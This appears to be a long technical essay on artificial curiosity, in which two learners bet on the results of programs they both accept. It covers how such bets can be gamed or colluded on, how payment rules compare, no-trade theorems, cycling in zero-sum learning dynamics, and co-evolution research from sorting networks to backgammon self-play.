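The agreement also has to cover when the experiment ends. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin 100 times, and the learners bet on whether heads are ahead at the end. The probability is 46 percent, since about 8 percent of runs end in a tie. If Left may stop the program whenever it likes, it can wait until heads are ahead by one. The probability that this happens within 100 tosses is 92 percent, so Left has doubled its chances without knowing anything about the coin. If the program contains the rule "stop as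 soon as heads are ahead", there is nothing wrong with the bet, because Right can work out the 92 percent before it accepts.

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes a neural version of the idea, in which a separate small network carries out the experiment. One of its outputs ends the run and another gives the yes-or-no result. The controller generates all of this network's weights before the world model predicts the result, so the stopping rule and the test cannot change after the outcome is known.

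Both modules can agree to a flawed test. They might accept a program that is supposed to count primes but counts 1 as a prime, and the reward would be based on the faulty count. Wrong answer keys cause similar trouble when language models set each other problems. The damage is limited here because what the loser learns about the program's output is still true. It would be misled only if it used the program to answer questions about primes.

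Left could also cheat by betting that the agent will end up at the east wall and then driving it there. The 1997 system prevents this because the agent carries out a program that both modules have accepted, and neither can take over partway. Left can still bet on its ability to control the agent. If it has found a sequence of moves that gets the agent to the wall from anywhere, it can put that sequence into the program. If Right doubts that it will work, Right loses the bet and learns something of lasting use. Steering is cheating when the procedure leaves a choice open and one of the bettors gets to make it. If both learners acted during the run, they would have to agree beforehand on who controls what, and each would need to refuse experiments in which the other's free choice decides the result.

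A learner could also prepare the environment before proposing the bet. Schmidhuber treats the storage cells as part of the changing environment, so an earlier program might write 5 into cell 15 and a later one might test whether the cell holds 5. Right helped choose the earlier program, but its table of instruction probabilities doesn't record past runs, and Right may be unable to use what happened. A program that begins by clearing the cell, as the corridor program did, removes the advantage. Herrmann and colleagues also make preparation part of the experiment, which may first have to reset the environment or move the agent to a starting position.

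### Secrets and trapdoors

Hidden information is harder to deal with, because a learner can't object to something it doesn't know about. According to *exploring the predictable*, the bet is fair because both modules, in agreeing on the program, also agree on the information and computation involved. But this covers only the information in the program, and one learner may also have seen something elsewhere. Suppose Left has just seen somebody open a door that is usually shut. Right gives "shut" a probability of 0.9, accepts the bet and loses, learning only that the door was open this once.

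This problem should be rare in the 1997 system because both modules belong to one agent and share the same inputs and memory cells. The fairness of the bet therefore depends on those shared inputs. Two learners with separate cameras could accept the same program while having very different information about how it would turn out.

The veto works better if Left has secretly looked at a coin. Right gives each side a probability of 0.5, so it expects to lose $c$ and refuses, even if it doesn't suspect that Left has looked.

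The same reasoning applies to most trapdoor questions, which are easy to pose and check but very hard to answer without a secret. Left could choose two large primes, show Right only their product, and ask whether the third-to-last digit of the smaller prime is even. Right would have to factor the product to find out, which is far beyond a small learner if the primes are large enough. Right therefore considers both answers equally likely and refuses the bet, because at even stakes it would be no better than a coin toss for Right, whatever Left knows. Self-play systems that reward one learner whenever the other fails a task lack this protection, so the first learner can gain by setting impossible tasks.

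The veto fails when a trapdoor question looks easier than it is. Left could show Right the same product and ask whether it has exactly two prime factors. Only about one in 200 numbers with 600 digits does. If Right goes by that frequency alone, it bets "no" with 99.5 percent confidence and loses. After a few losses, it should learn to answer "yes" whenever Left proposes a number. Left can respond by mixing in other numbers, but once Right is back at even odds, it refuses the experiment. So Left gains from such a question only while Right relies on the wrong statistics, and must then find another that looks easier than it is.

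In the 1997 system, a module would have difficulty keeping primes secret from the other, because both modules draw the program and use the same storage. A more realistic secret is the answer to a long computation that one module has in effect memorized.

The veto can also block experiments that would have taught a learner something. A statistical learner will refuse to bet on whether the next digit of π is even, just as it would refuse to bet on a coin toss. Yet the other learner may have the short program that computes the digits, and the refusing learner might be able to learn it. The refusing learner can't tell a regularity it could learn from one it could never work out, because both leave it at even odds.

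### Why collusion does not pay

Two learners could also try to cheat together. If the system paid the winner of each bet 1 and charged the loser nothing, the pair could toss a coin 1,000 times, always bet on opposite sides and collect about 500 each. Under zero-sum payment, each bet adds zero to the pair's combined intrinsic reward, so no joint plan can bring that total above zero. The same 1,000 tosses would leave them with a combined total of $-2{,}000c$, and losing on purpose wouldn't help, since everything one learner gives away goes to the other.

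This argument covers only intrinsic reward. If an experiment also brings a module external reward, getting it run may be worth losing the bet. For example, a module might accept a bet it is sure to lose on a program that takes the agent past a source of food.

Because the bets are zero-sum, the learners also have no joint reason to make them. Each experiment lowers their combined reward by $2c$, so the best they can do together is zero, which they get by vetoing every experiment. An individual learner still has a reason to bet when it expects to win. But if a designer trained both learners on their combined reward, as is common for cooperating agents, they would learn to veto every experiment.

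### Paying for degrees of belief

Bets at even stakes ignore how sure the learners are. Suppose Left gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and Right gives it 0.6. Both want to bet on "yes", and there is no bet unless Right takes "no", from which it expects $-0.2 - c$. If the answer is "yes" in 90 percent of runs, Right could learn a lot from the experiment, but it is never run.

The learners could bargain over the odds. Left could buy a ticket from Right for 0.75 that is worth 1 if the answer is "yes", and each would expect to gain 0.15. But they would first have to agree on a price, which a logarithmic score makes unnecessary. Such a score is a possible extension of the 1997 system, in which the stake did not depend on the probabilities the modules gave.

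Before the run, each learner commits to a probability for every possible result. Write $A(x)$ for the probability that Left gave to the result $x$ that actually occurs, and $B(x)$ for Right's. Left then receives

$$\ln A(x) - \ln B(x),$$

and Right receives the same amount with the opposite sign, so the game is still zero-sum. If $P$ is the true distribution of results, Left's average payment is

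$$\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{A(x)}{B(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{B(x)} - \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{A(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,B) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,A).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the 1995 agent used to compare its estimates before and after an observation. Here it measures how far each forecast is from the truth, and the learner with the smaller divergence wins on average. In the example, Left gains $\ln(0.9/0.6) \approx 0.41$ if the answer is "yes" and loses $\ln(0.4/0.1) \approx 1.39$ if it is "no". The answer is "yes" in 90 percent of runs, so Left gains an average of 0.23 per run.

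Left can't influence the term that contains Right's forecast, so for a single experiment it does best by stating its actual belief. This is less certain over many experiments, since a learner might hide what it knows to lure the other into larger bets later. Schmidhuber describes the modules as trying to lure each other into agreeing to surprising experiments.

Both learners also have a reason to accept. Based on their own beliefs, Left expects $\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)$ and Right expects $\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,A)$. Both amounts are positive when the forecasts differ and zero when they match. Before costs, the two kinds of payment compare as follows.

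| Left's probability of "yes" | Right's probability of "yes" | Even stakes of 1 | Log score: Left expects | Log score: Right expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Bet: Left expects 0.80, Right 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | No bet | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | No bet | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | No bet | 0 | 0 |

The logarithmic score closes the gap at 0.9 and 0.6, and a coin known to be fair still earns neither learner anything. But the score creates a problem when Left assigns 0.99 and Right assigns 0.5, for example because Left has already looked at the coin or knows the secret primes. Right would refuse a bet at even stakes, but with the logarithmic score it expects to gain 1.61, because it thinks Left's near-certain prediction will be wrong half the time. Left's prediction is correct, so Right loses 0.68. Left can repeat this with a new coin or a new pair of primes,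 and Right never learns anything that would help it next time.

A reward rule that lets one learner teach an unsure partner about the digits of π also lets it gain reward from secrets. Even stakes keep out most secrets, but also much of what could be taught. The logarithmic score probably suits learners that share all their observations and have similar computing power, and even stakes are safer otherwise.

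Under the logarithmic score, a learner that gives zero probability to something that then happens would lose an infinite amount. Restricting all forecasts to between 0.01 and 0.99 limits the loss to about 4.6. The learners also have to commit to their forecasts at the same time, or one could copy the other's forecast and never lose anything.

### Would rational learners bet at all?

If Left is willing to bet at 99 percent, Right should probably allow for the possibility that Left has information Right lacks. Economists have proved theorems based on this concern that seem to rule out the whole scheme.

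The best-known result, which Robert Aumann proved in 1976, concerns people with a common prior, meaning that they gave everything the same probabilities before receiving any private information. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) states the result for two players. If it is common knowledge that one gives an event probability $\eta_1$ and the other gives it $\eta_2$, then $\eta_1 = \eta_2$. (Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.) The paper also describes a theorem about bets, which it defines as payments that add up to zero. In a finite model, the players have a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that all of them expect to gain. The 1997 bets meet this definition except for the running cost, which only makes them less attractive.

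Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a similar result for markets in 1982. As *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) summarizes it, if Bayesian traders share a common prior and start from an efficient allocation, no new information, public or private, can lead them to a trade that everybody accepts. The reason, according to *Will AI Trade?* (2025), is that an offer to trade reveals something about what the other side knows.

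Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely and each learner receives a private hint that is right 80 percent of the time. Left's hint is "yes" and Right's is "no". Each gives its own side a probability of 0.8 and expects to gain $0.6 - c$. But when Right accepts, Left can infer that Right's hint was "no". The two hints are equally reliable, so they cancel and Left returns to 0.5. Right reasons the same way, and both withdraw. If Left's hint is instead right 90 percent of the time and both know this, the combined evidence gives "yes" a probability of 0.69, so Left would still like to bet but Right would not.

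The main reply is that the 1997 modules differ greatly from the agents in these theorems. They begin with random programs, change themselves in different ways and don't reason about why the other accepted, so there is no particular reason for them to have a common prior. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves that either a common prior exists or there is a trade that all the agents find agreeable. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the learners will find such a trade or that the trade concerns anything they could learn.

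Different priors are not always enough to make trade possible, either. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that if an asset meets a condition called "threshold verifiability", agents cannot trade on commonly known disagreement, whatever their priors. If the asset does not meet the condition, infinitely many sets of priors allow such trade.

Agents can come to disagree after receiving the same public information. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Alice and Bob each start with 5 units of a good in each of three possible states. After processing a piece of public information differently, both prefer an arrangement in which Alice has 4.81, 5.30 and 4.81 units in the three states and Bob has 5.19, 4.70 and 5.19. The total is 10 in every state, so Alice is betting on the second state and Bob is betting against it. Two learners with different learning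 rules could likewise end up betting against each other after watching the same experiment.

Agents with limited awareness or computation may trade even with a common prior. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) gives a model with five equally likely states in which Alice and Bob have limited awareness and speculative trade is possible. *Will AI Trade?* argues that limits on computation can have the same effect, but it uses "trade" very loosely, to mean any failure to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This doesn't establish that limited agents would accept a particular zero-sum bet.

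The limits on computation seem to me the more convincing part of the reply, at least for bets on programs.

An ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows, so it could never disagree with another such agent about whether the sum of the first thousand primes is odd. Two real learners can disagree about this even when they have the same data, because one has found the rule and the other hasn't. None of these papers covers the 1997 system, so the reply is an inference from their results and from Schmidhuber's description of the modules.

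The reply explains why limited learners would start to bet, but not why they would continue. A learner that has lost 30 of its last 40 bets can learn to refuse the next one without modeling what its opponent knows. That learner probably also has more left to discover. Copying the winner onto the loser also leaves the two with less to bet on. As the learners get better at judging when to bet, they should therefore bet less often. Neither the theorems nor Schmidhuber's small simulations show how good the learners can become before they stop betting.

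If a designer tried to keep the learners betting by giving each a bonus larger than $c$ for every experiment, the pair could collect reward indefinitely by tossing coins. This is the collusion that zero-sum rewards were meant to prevent.

### Questions on which neither learner has an opinion

Betting also misses regularities that neither learner suspects. Schmidhuber expects the learners to focus on aspects of the environment where they "still have confident but different opinions". If both consider every value of the next digit of π equally likely, neither has a reason to bet, and the program that computes the digit goes unused even if both could learn it easily.

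The modules can still find such regularities by accident. Their tables are random early on, so they will sometimes place opposite bets on questions about which neither has learned anything. The result may give one of them its first informed prediction, which it can then use against the other. Random changes to a module's own table can do the same. But these accidental bets lose reward on average, and the modules will make fewer of them as they learn to veto experiments that lose reward.

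An agent rewarded for learning progress, as in 1991, doesn't have this problem. It earns reward whenever its predictions improve, even on a question where it started with a pure guess. But it has to try the question a few times before any progress shows, and on a noisy question those trials are wasted. The betting system avoids much of that waste by waiting until one learner has a prediction it will bet on.

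## Do two such learners settle, go round in circles or run out of surprises?

All three can happen, depending mostly on what the learners bet about. If they bet on a fixed experiment, they should settle on the right answer. If they try to predict each other's choices, many learning methods go round in circles. If the world contains only a limited number of regularities they can learn, the betting should eventually stop. The evidence is mostly mathematics about much simpler games, so applying it to the 1997 system takes some inference.

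### Guessing each other's coins

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. Left wins 1 from Right if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ. If Left plays heads with probability $p$ and Right plays heads with probability $q$, Left expects to win

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If Right plays heads 60 percent of the time, Left does best by always playing heads. Right's best reply is then to always play tails, after which Left should switch to tails, and so on. The game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, is for both to play heads exactly half the time.

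At the equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, so the record of their play has no pattern. If two learners were rewarded only for guessing each other's free choices, perfect learning would therefore make those choices random.

A bet on an experiment works differently because neither learner chooses the result. Suppose an experiment ends in "yes" with probability $s$. Left bets "yes" with probability $a$ and Right does so with probability $b$. At a stake of 1, Left expects to win

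$$(a-b)(2s-1).$$

In the corridor example, the answer was always "yes", $a$ was 0.9 and $b$ was 0.2, so Left gained 0.70 on average. Left's best choice here depends only on $s$, whereas in matching pennies it depends on what Right does. If "yes" is the likelier answer, each learner gains by betting on it more often, whatever the other does. If both raised their probabilities by 0.1 at a time, they would agree after eight steps, even without copying, and neither would have a reason to change back. If $s$ is one half, the formula gives zero for every $a$ and $b$, so no choice is better than another.

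The learners also choose which experiments to run, and this can set them going round in circles again. Suppose Right can remember the answer to only one of two experiments and is confidently wrong about the other. Left proposes the one Right has forgotten, Right relearns it and forgets the other, and Left switches back. This is matching pennies again, with Right trying to match Left's choice. The learners would also go round in circles if an experiment tested what one of them was about to do.

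### Why simple learning spirals outwards

With $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$, Left's expected winnings in matching pennies are simply $xy$. This is the simplest example of a zero-sum game in which learning by gradients fails. Let $x$ and $y$ be any real numbers for now. Left controls $x$ and wants to make $xy$ larger, while Right controls $y$ and wants to make it smaller. If both take a step of size $h$ in their best direction at the same time, the new values are

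$$x' = x + hy, \qquad y' = y - hx.$$

Squaring and adding them gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium at zero by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$, 100 steps take the learners around the equilibrium about 1.6 times and leave them 1.64 times as far away as they started. This happens because each step is at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium, so it always ends slightly farther out. Smaller steps reduce the error but do not remove it, and 200 steps of 0.05 still multiply the distance by 1.28. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the learners circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

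The average position over a full circle is zero, so the learners' average play can be at the equilibrium even though they never reach it. Researchers therefore distinguish convergence of the average from "last-iterate" convergence, in which the current strategies approach the equilibrium. Small changes to the learning rule determine which occurs. The following distances are for learners that start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and use steps of 0.1.

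| Learning rule | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both learners step at the same time | 1.64 |
| They take turns, and Right sees Left's new value | Stays between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both look one step ahead | 0.61 |
| Both step at the same time, but Right pays Left an extra $y^2/4$ | 0.14 |

To look ahead, both learners calculate where a normal step would take them, compute the gradient there, and apply it from their original position. This is the extragradient method. In this game, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1-h^2+h^4}$, so the last iterate converges for any $h$ between 0 and 1. The extra payoff term in the last row acts like friction because it penalizes Right for extreme strategies. It changes the game, but the equilibrium stays at zero and the payoffs still cancel.

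### What the theorems guarantee

Circling also occurs with learning rules that don't use gradients, and in other games. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader" in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*. A player using such a rule adds up what each action would have earned so far and favors the actions with the highest totals. A penalty, the regularizer, keeps the player from putting all its probability on the action with the highest total. In one well-known rule of this kind, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total.

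The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, as in matching pennies. For almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different regularizers.

The proof first represents the state of play as a point, given by the differences between the totals for each player's actions, and shows that learning moves any region of these points without changing its volume. It then finds a quantity that stays constant during play and keeps the points from escaping to infinity, such as the distance from zero in the $xy$ game. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a process that preserves volume and stays within bounds will, from almost every starting point, keep returning close to where it started.

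The result applies to continuous time, where steps are infinitely small. With steps of ordinary size, the players may spiral outward instead of circling, as the $xy$ example shows.

The players look successful by the usual measure, regret, even while they circle. Regret is how much more a player would have gained on average by using the best fixed strategy from the start. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that it falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time played, against any opponent. A designer therefore can't tell from low regret whether two learners have settled.

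The players gradually abandon any actions that no equilibrium uses, then circle among the rest. They are certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomness. A bet on one fixed experiment is such a game whenever one answer is more likely than the other, because both learners should then bet on that answer. The theorem thus agrees with the direct calculation that these learners settle when the question is about the world but circle when it is about each other.

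Work on generative adversarial networks offers a different kind of guarantee. In these systems, a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the two networks converge if they learn at suitably different speeds. Usually the discriminator learns faster. If the generator changes slowly enough, it improves against a discriminator that has already adapted to it.

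The conditions are demanding. Both learning rates must shrink over time, but slowly enough that the learners can still travel any distance, and the slower rate must become negligible compared with the faster one. The gradients must change smoothly, which excludes the common ReLU networks. The networks' weights and the random errors in the gradients must stay bounded. Most importantly, the fast learner must settle whenever the slow one holds still, and the slow learner must settle against a fast learner that has fully adapted. Even then, the networks reach only a local equilibrium, where neither can improve by a small change. Schmidhuber similarly notes in his 2020 survey that such proofs do not show that the learners reach the best solution.

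The $xy$ game fails the most important condition. If $x$ stays at 1, Right can always gain by lowering $y$ further, so it never settles. Different speeds don't help, since with constant rates $h_1$ and $h_2$ the learners still spiral outwards, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h_1h_2}$ per step. The extra payment of $y^2/4$ fixes this by making Right settle at $y = -2x$, which pulls $x$ back towards zero. Heusel and colleagues similarly suggest adding a penalty on large weights to help meet their conditions. They report a much weaker guarantee for networks that learn at comparable speeds. The pair keeps returning to a neighborhood of the solution, but this neighborhood can be very large.

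For the 1990 agent, this suggests letting the world model learn faster than the controller, so that the model can learn to predict one part of the world before the controller moves on. The right approach is less clear for the 1997 system, because both modules propose experiments and make predictions, so neither is the natural choice to learn more slowly.

Convergence is also a questionable goal for curious learners. The designer of an image generator wants it to reach a good state and stay there, but two curious learners at equilibrium have nothing left to surprise each other with. Their designer wants them to keep moving on to questions they haven't already answered.

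### Predicting a rational opponent

Cleverer players may not be able to avoid circling by learning to predict each other. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that learning to predict an opponent can be impossible even for perfectly rational players, whatever learning rule they use.

Foster and Young's game is matching pennies with a small random amount added to each payoff before play begins. Each player learns only its own payoffs. In their illustration, the players win ice cream, milk shakes, cokes and chips, and neither knows how much the other likes them. The prizes stay the same from day to day.

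A rational player randomizes only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. With these payoffs, Right expects that only if it predicts one exact probability that Left will play heads, say 0.5137 followed by infinitely many more digits. After ten rounds, there are only about a million possible histories ($4^{10}$), so Right's learning rule can have produced at most about a million different predictions. The probability that one of them is exactly the required number is zero.

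So if the players think only one round ahead, both almost certainly choose heads or tails outright. If both also predicted well, each would know the other's choice. But one wants to match and the other to differ, so one of them would switch, and the other's prediction would be wrong. Most of the proof extends this argument to players who plan further ahead and might sacrifice a round now to gain later.

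The theorem holds when the random additions are small enough and both players learn only from the actions they observe. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that its average squared prediction error does not go to zero. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. According to the published abstract, predictions differ substantially from the true probabilities "a positive fraction of the time", so they could still be good in many rounds. The observed frequencies of heads and tails might still approach their equilibrium values.

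The theorem does not strictly apply to the 1997 modules because they are not perfectly rational. They draw their answers from tables of probabilities and may keep randomizing even when one answer is better. But the argument does identify a real difference between an opponent's habit, which disappears once somebody exploits it and the opponent reacts, and the rule about sums of primes, which remains true no matter how many bets it has decided.

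### Two machines at Bell Laboratories

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines that played matching pennies by searching for such habits. David Hagelbarger built the first, a "sequence extrapolating robot". Claude Shannon then built a simplified version with about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as its memory. According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote in a 1953 memo that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to John von Neumann's. A character in Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" wins by reading his opponents, whereas the recommended strategy in von Neumann's game theory is to play at random.

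*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked. Each distinguished eight situations, depending on whether a player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether it had repeated or changed its choice between them. Hagelbarger's machine kept a counter for each situation, running from −3 to +3, which recorded whether repeating or changing would have won more often. It followed the counter if it had won the last two times in that situation, followed it three times in four if it had won once, and played at random if it had lost both times. Shannon's machine tracked the opponent's behaviour instead. If the opponent had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted the same again, and otherwise it played at random.

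Their colleagues argued about which machine was better, and eventually somebody built a third to connect the two and umpire several thousand games. Hagelbarger reported in 1956 that the smaller machine won by a ratio of about 55 to 45.

Breazu and colleagues reproduced this result in software. Shannon's machine won all ten games of 100 rounds, by an average of 55.8 to 44.2. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three of the games after 50 rounds, probably because neither machine had enough data yet to predict well. A newer program that searches the whole history for repeated patterns beat both machines, and its average score against Shannon's was 57.3 to 42.7.

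Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines were early learners that earned points only by predicting each other, and their contest did not end at the equilibrium. A player that tossed a coin would have broken even against either machine. Hagelbarger's machine lost because it had habits that Shannon's could detect, and playing randomly after two losses did not protect it enough. Both machines adjusted their predictions but could not change their rules for making them, so Shannon's machine kept its advantage. If the loser could have copied the winner or rewritten its own rules, its habits would probably have disappeared, leaving the engineers with new knowledge only about the two machines.

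### How long a finite stock lasts

The learners can learn something lasting from bets on experiments, but each lesson can surprise them only once unless they forget it. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each with a fixed answer that either learner could remember. At first, both learners have a confident opinion on every question, and each opinion is independently right with probability one half. On average, they disagree on 500 questions, are both right on 250 and both wrong on 250.

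If the loser of each bet copies only the winner's answer to that question, the learners bet about 500 times and then stop. By then they agree on every question and are right on about 750. The other 250 answers are still wrong, but no bet can reveal this because the learners share the same errors. If the loser instead copies the winner entirely, the two are identical after a single bet, so betting stops with only about 500 right answers.

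To continue, the learners need a source of new disagreement. Suppose one of them changes its answer to a randomly chosen question, they bet on it, and the loser copies the winner's answer. They then repeat this with another random question.

| Random changes | Bets | Shared errors corrected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 158 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 58 |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 1,000 | 21 |

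The number of discoveries falls by almost two thirds in each row while the number of surprises stays the same, so a designer who counted only surprises would miss the decline. Most of the later bets only restore an answer that both learners knew before one of them changed it.

The learners also have little reason to make these changes. Random changes are profitable on average only while more than half of the shared answers are wrong. When the random changes begin, three quarters are right, so a learner that changes one at random loses the bet three times out of four, for an average result of −0.5 per change. The average falls further as the remaining errors disappear. A learner that keeps only profitable changes, as the success-story algorithm is meant to do, should learn to leave its answers alone and wait for the other to make a mistake. If both do this, betting stops with errors remaining.

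This model is pessimistic because it treats discoveries as random guesses. A learner that knows how to measure one corridor has a better than even chance with the next, and one discovery may suggest others. The model also has a fixed list of questions, whereas a general programming language can express infinitely many. But the penalty per step makes even that supply finite, because a program that runs too long loses more in penalties than it can win, and only finitely many different programs finish soon enough. To keep the learners going, a designer would have to raise the stakes or lower the penalty as the easy questions run out.

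### Does past progress predict more?

If surprises become rare, a learner needs a way to judge where the next discovery might be. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, May 2026) examines whether past progress on some data predicts further progress. It covers a single ideal compressor, with no betting between learners.

The compressor describes the data in two parts, a model and the remaining details. It tries more and more complex models, and makes progress when a more complex model saves more bits than it costs. Say it has searched all models below $t$ bits and the last progress came at $m$ bits. The "stagnation length" is then $t - m$. For data of length $n$, the probability of any further progress is

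$$2^{-(t-m)+O(\log n)}.$$

Each additional bit of stagnation halves this estimate. The term $O(\log n)$ permits an error factor as large as some power of $n$, so the formula is of little use until the stagnation is much longer than the logarithm of $n$. Beyond that, the time since the last progress matters far more than the size or number of earlier advances. Many practical systems instead rely mainly on the size of the latest improvement.

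The result depends on a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible string of data is. The formula holds approximately if the data are typed at random, and also if they are the output of a randomly typed program. But the second assumption is more optimistic. When the compressed data are still 100 bits longer than $t$, further progress is about 99 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, and the expected saving is about 2,475 times as large. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect practically no further progress under a third prior, which also penalizes long-running programs.

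The theory measures effort by model complexity, where $t$ bits correspond to the longest time that any halting program of $t$ bits can run. This time grows faster than any computable function, so the experiments used real running times instead. They ran all programs up to a certain length in three simple systems, stopping each program after at most 100,000 steps. There were about 120 million programs in 2-tag (which rewrites strings of letters), 34 million in Rule 110 (a cellular automaton) and 2.3 billion in Brainfuck (a minimal programming language).

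For each output, the experimenters tracked how the length of the shortest program that produced it fell as the time limit increased. In all three systems, the longer an output had gone without progress, the less progress remained on average. Under the third prior, prospects for further progress were better here than in theory. These are exhaustive searches through tiny programs, so they support the general trend but don't show how fast it would appear in a learning neural network.

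A betting pair could use the result by returning to topics where a recent bet improved a model and leaving those where many experiments have changed nothing. Disagreement alone can't guide this choice, because it shows that at least one learner is wrong about a question but not how much is left to learn about related questions. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make the related point that competing agents in general still have to judge where they can make further progress.

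A rule of this kind would sometimes abandon a topic too early. For every possible pattern of progress, even a very long stagnation followed by a large advance, there are data that closely follow it. Such data, like the digits of π, are only rare under the paper's priors. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect the full history of progress to matter more in structured domains such as biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to uncover new puzzles. They have not yet found a prior that favors such domains.

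## What has research on co-evolution found about learners that test each other?

Co-evolution is a kind of evolutionary search in which a candidate's score depends on other candidates. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one by a fixed standard, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. Competitive co-evolution usually has two populations, and the algorithm scores each against the other. If one population holds solutions and the other holds tests, a test's score rises whenever a solution fails it. Individual candidates don't learn, so the "learner" is the whole population. Researchers have run such contests since about 1990, often on a much larger scale than Schmidhuber's simulations, and they know of several ways progress can stop.

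### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed series of comparisons. Each comparison looks at two given positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. Networks that use fewer comparisons are better. For lists of 16 numbers, two researchers needed 65 comparisons in 1962 and thought this was the minimum, but others got down to 63 in 1964 and to 60 in 1969.

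In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to evolve such networks. His population contained 65,536 of them, each with 60 to 120 comparisons, on a grid where neighbors mated. The program scored each network by how many lists from a random sample it sorted correctly. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network needed 65 comparisons. Hillis saw two reasons why the search got no further. The population settled on reasonable networks that had to get worse before they could improve, and after a few generations nearly every network passed most of the tests, so the scores barely distinguished better networks from worse ones.

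He then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a set of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exploited it multiplied, and the flaw became a disadvantage. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, and the runs did not tend to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations.

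The figures 65 and 61 are for the best network of each kind. Hillis writes that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives no averages. He also started every network with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best known designs, so evolution mainly had to find the second half.

### Why self-play worked in backgammon

Self-play is co-evolution with a single population, or even a single player. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a neural network, to play backgammon against itself, and it later became one of the best players in the world. It learned by temporal differences, adjusting each estimate of who would win toward its estimate one move later.

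In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair suspected that TD-Gammon succeeded mainly because of self-play and the nature of backgammon, so they tested self-play without its learning algorithm. Their network started with all 3,980 weights at zero. They made a challenger by adding random noise to the current champion's weights, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. Later they required five wins out of six, then seven out of eight. After 100,000 generations, the champion won about 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences.

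Part of the explanation is that a player's own current version is always an opponent of suitable strength. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this by training new players against fixed opponents taken from the first run. Players facing a weak opponent learned quickly at first and then more slowly, while those facing a strong one learned very slowly at first and sped up later. Players whose opponent improved along with them did better than both, on average over four runs. The result of a game between equals also provides more information, 1 bit by Shannon's measure, compared with 0.08 bits for a game that one side wins 99 percent of the time.

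In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) accepts that Pollack and Blair's method is interesting but rejects their conclusion. He reports that his 1992 network of nearly the same design won 55.7 percent of its games against Pubeval, while their players won 40 to 45 percent. He estimates the difference at 400 to 550 points in the rating system used for human tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their procedure, his best player won 41 percent, and its weights stayed so small that the network could compute little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Self-play evidently made a very crude learner competent, but how much further a player got depended on how it learned.

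### A generator with a friend and an enemy

In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack devised a game that is only about prediction. One population generates strings of bits, and two other populations try to predict them. A generator gains when the "friendly" predictors are right and when the "hostile" ones are wrong. The generators are deterministic, so they can't produce random bits, but a string can still be too complicated for a given predictor.

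To see the friend's role in a simplified version, suppose the friend predicts each bit from the previous two bits, the enemy predicts it from only the previous one, and the generator's score is the friend's accuracy minus the enemy's.

| Repeated string | Friend is right | Enemy is right | Generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0011 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 00010111 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

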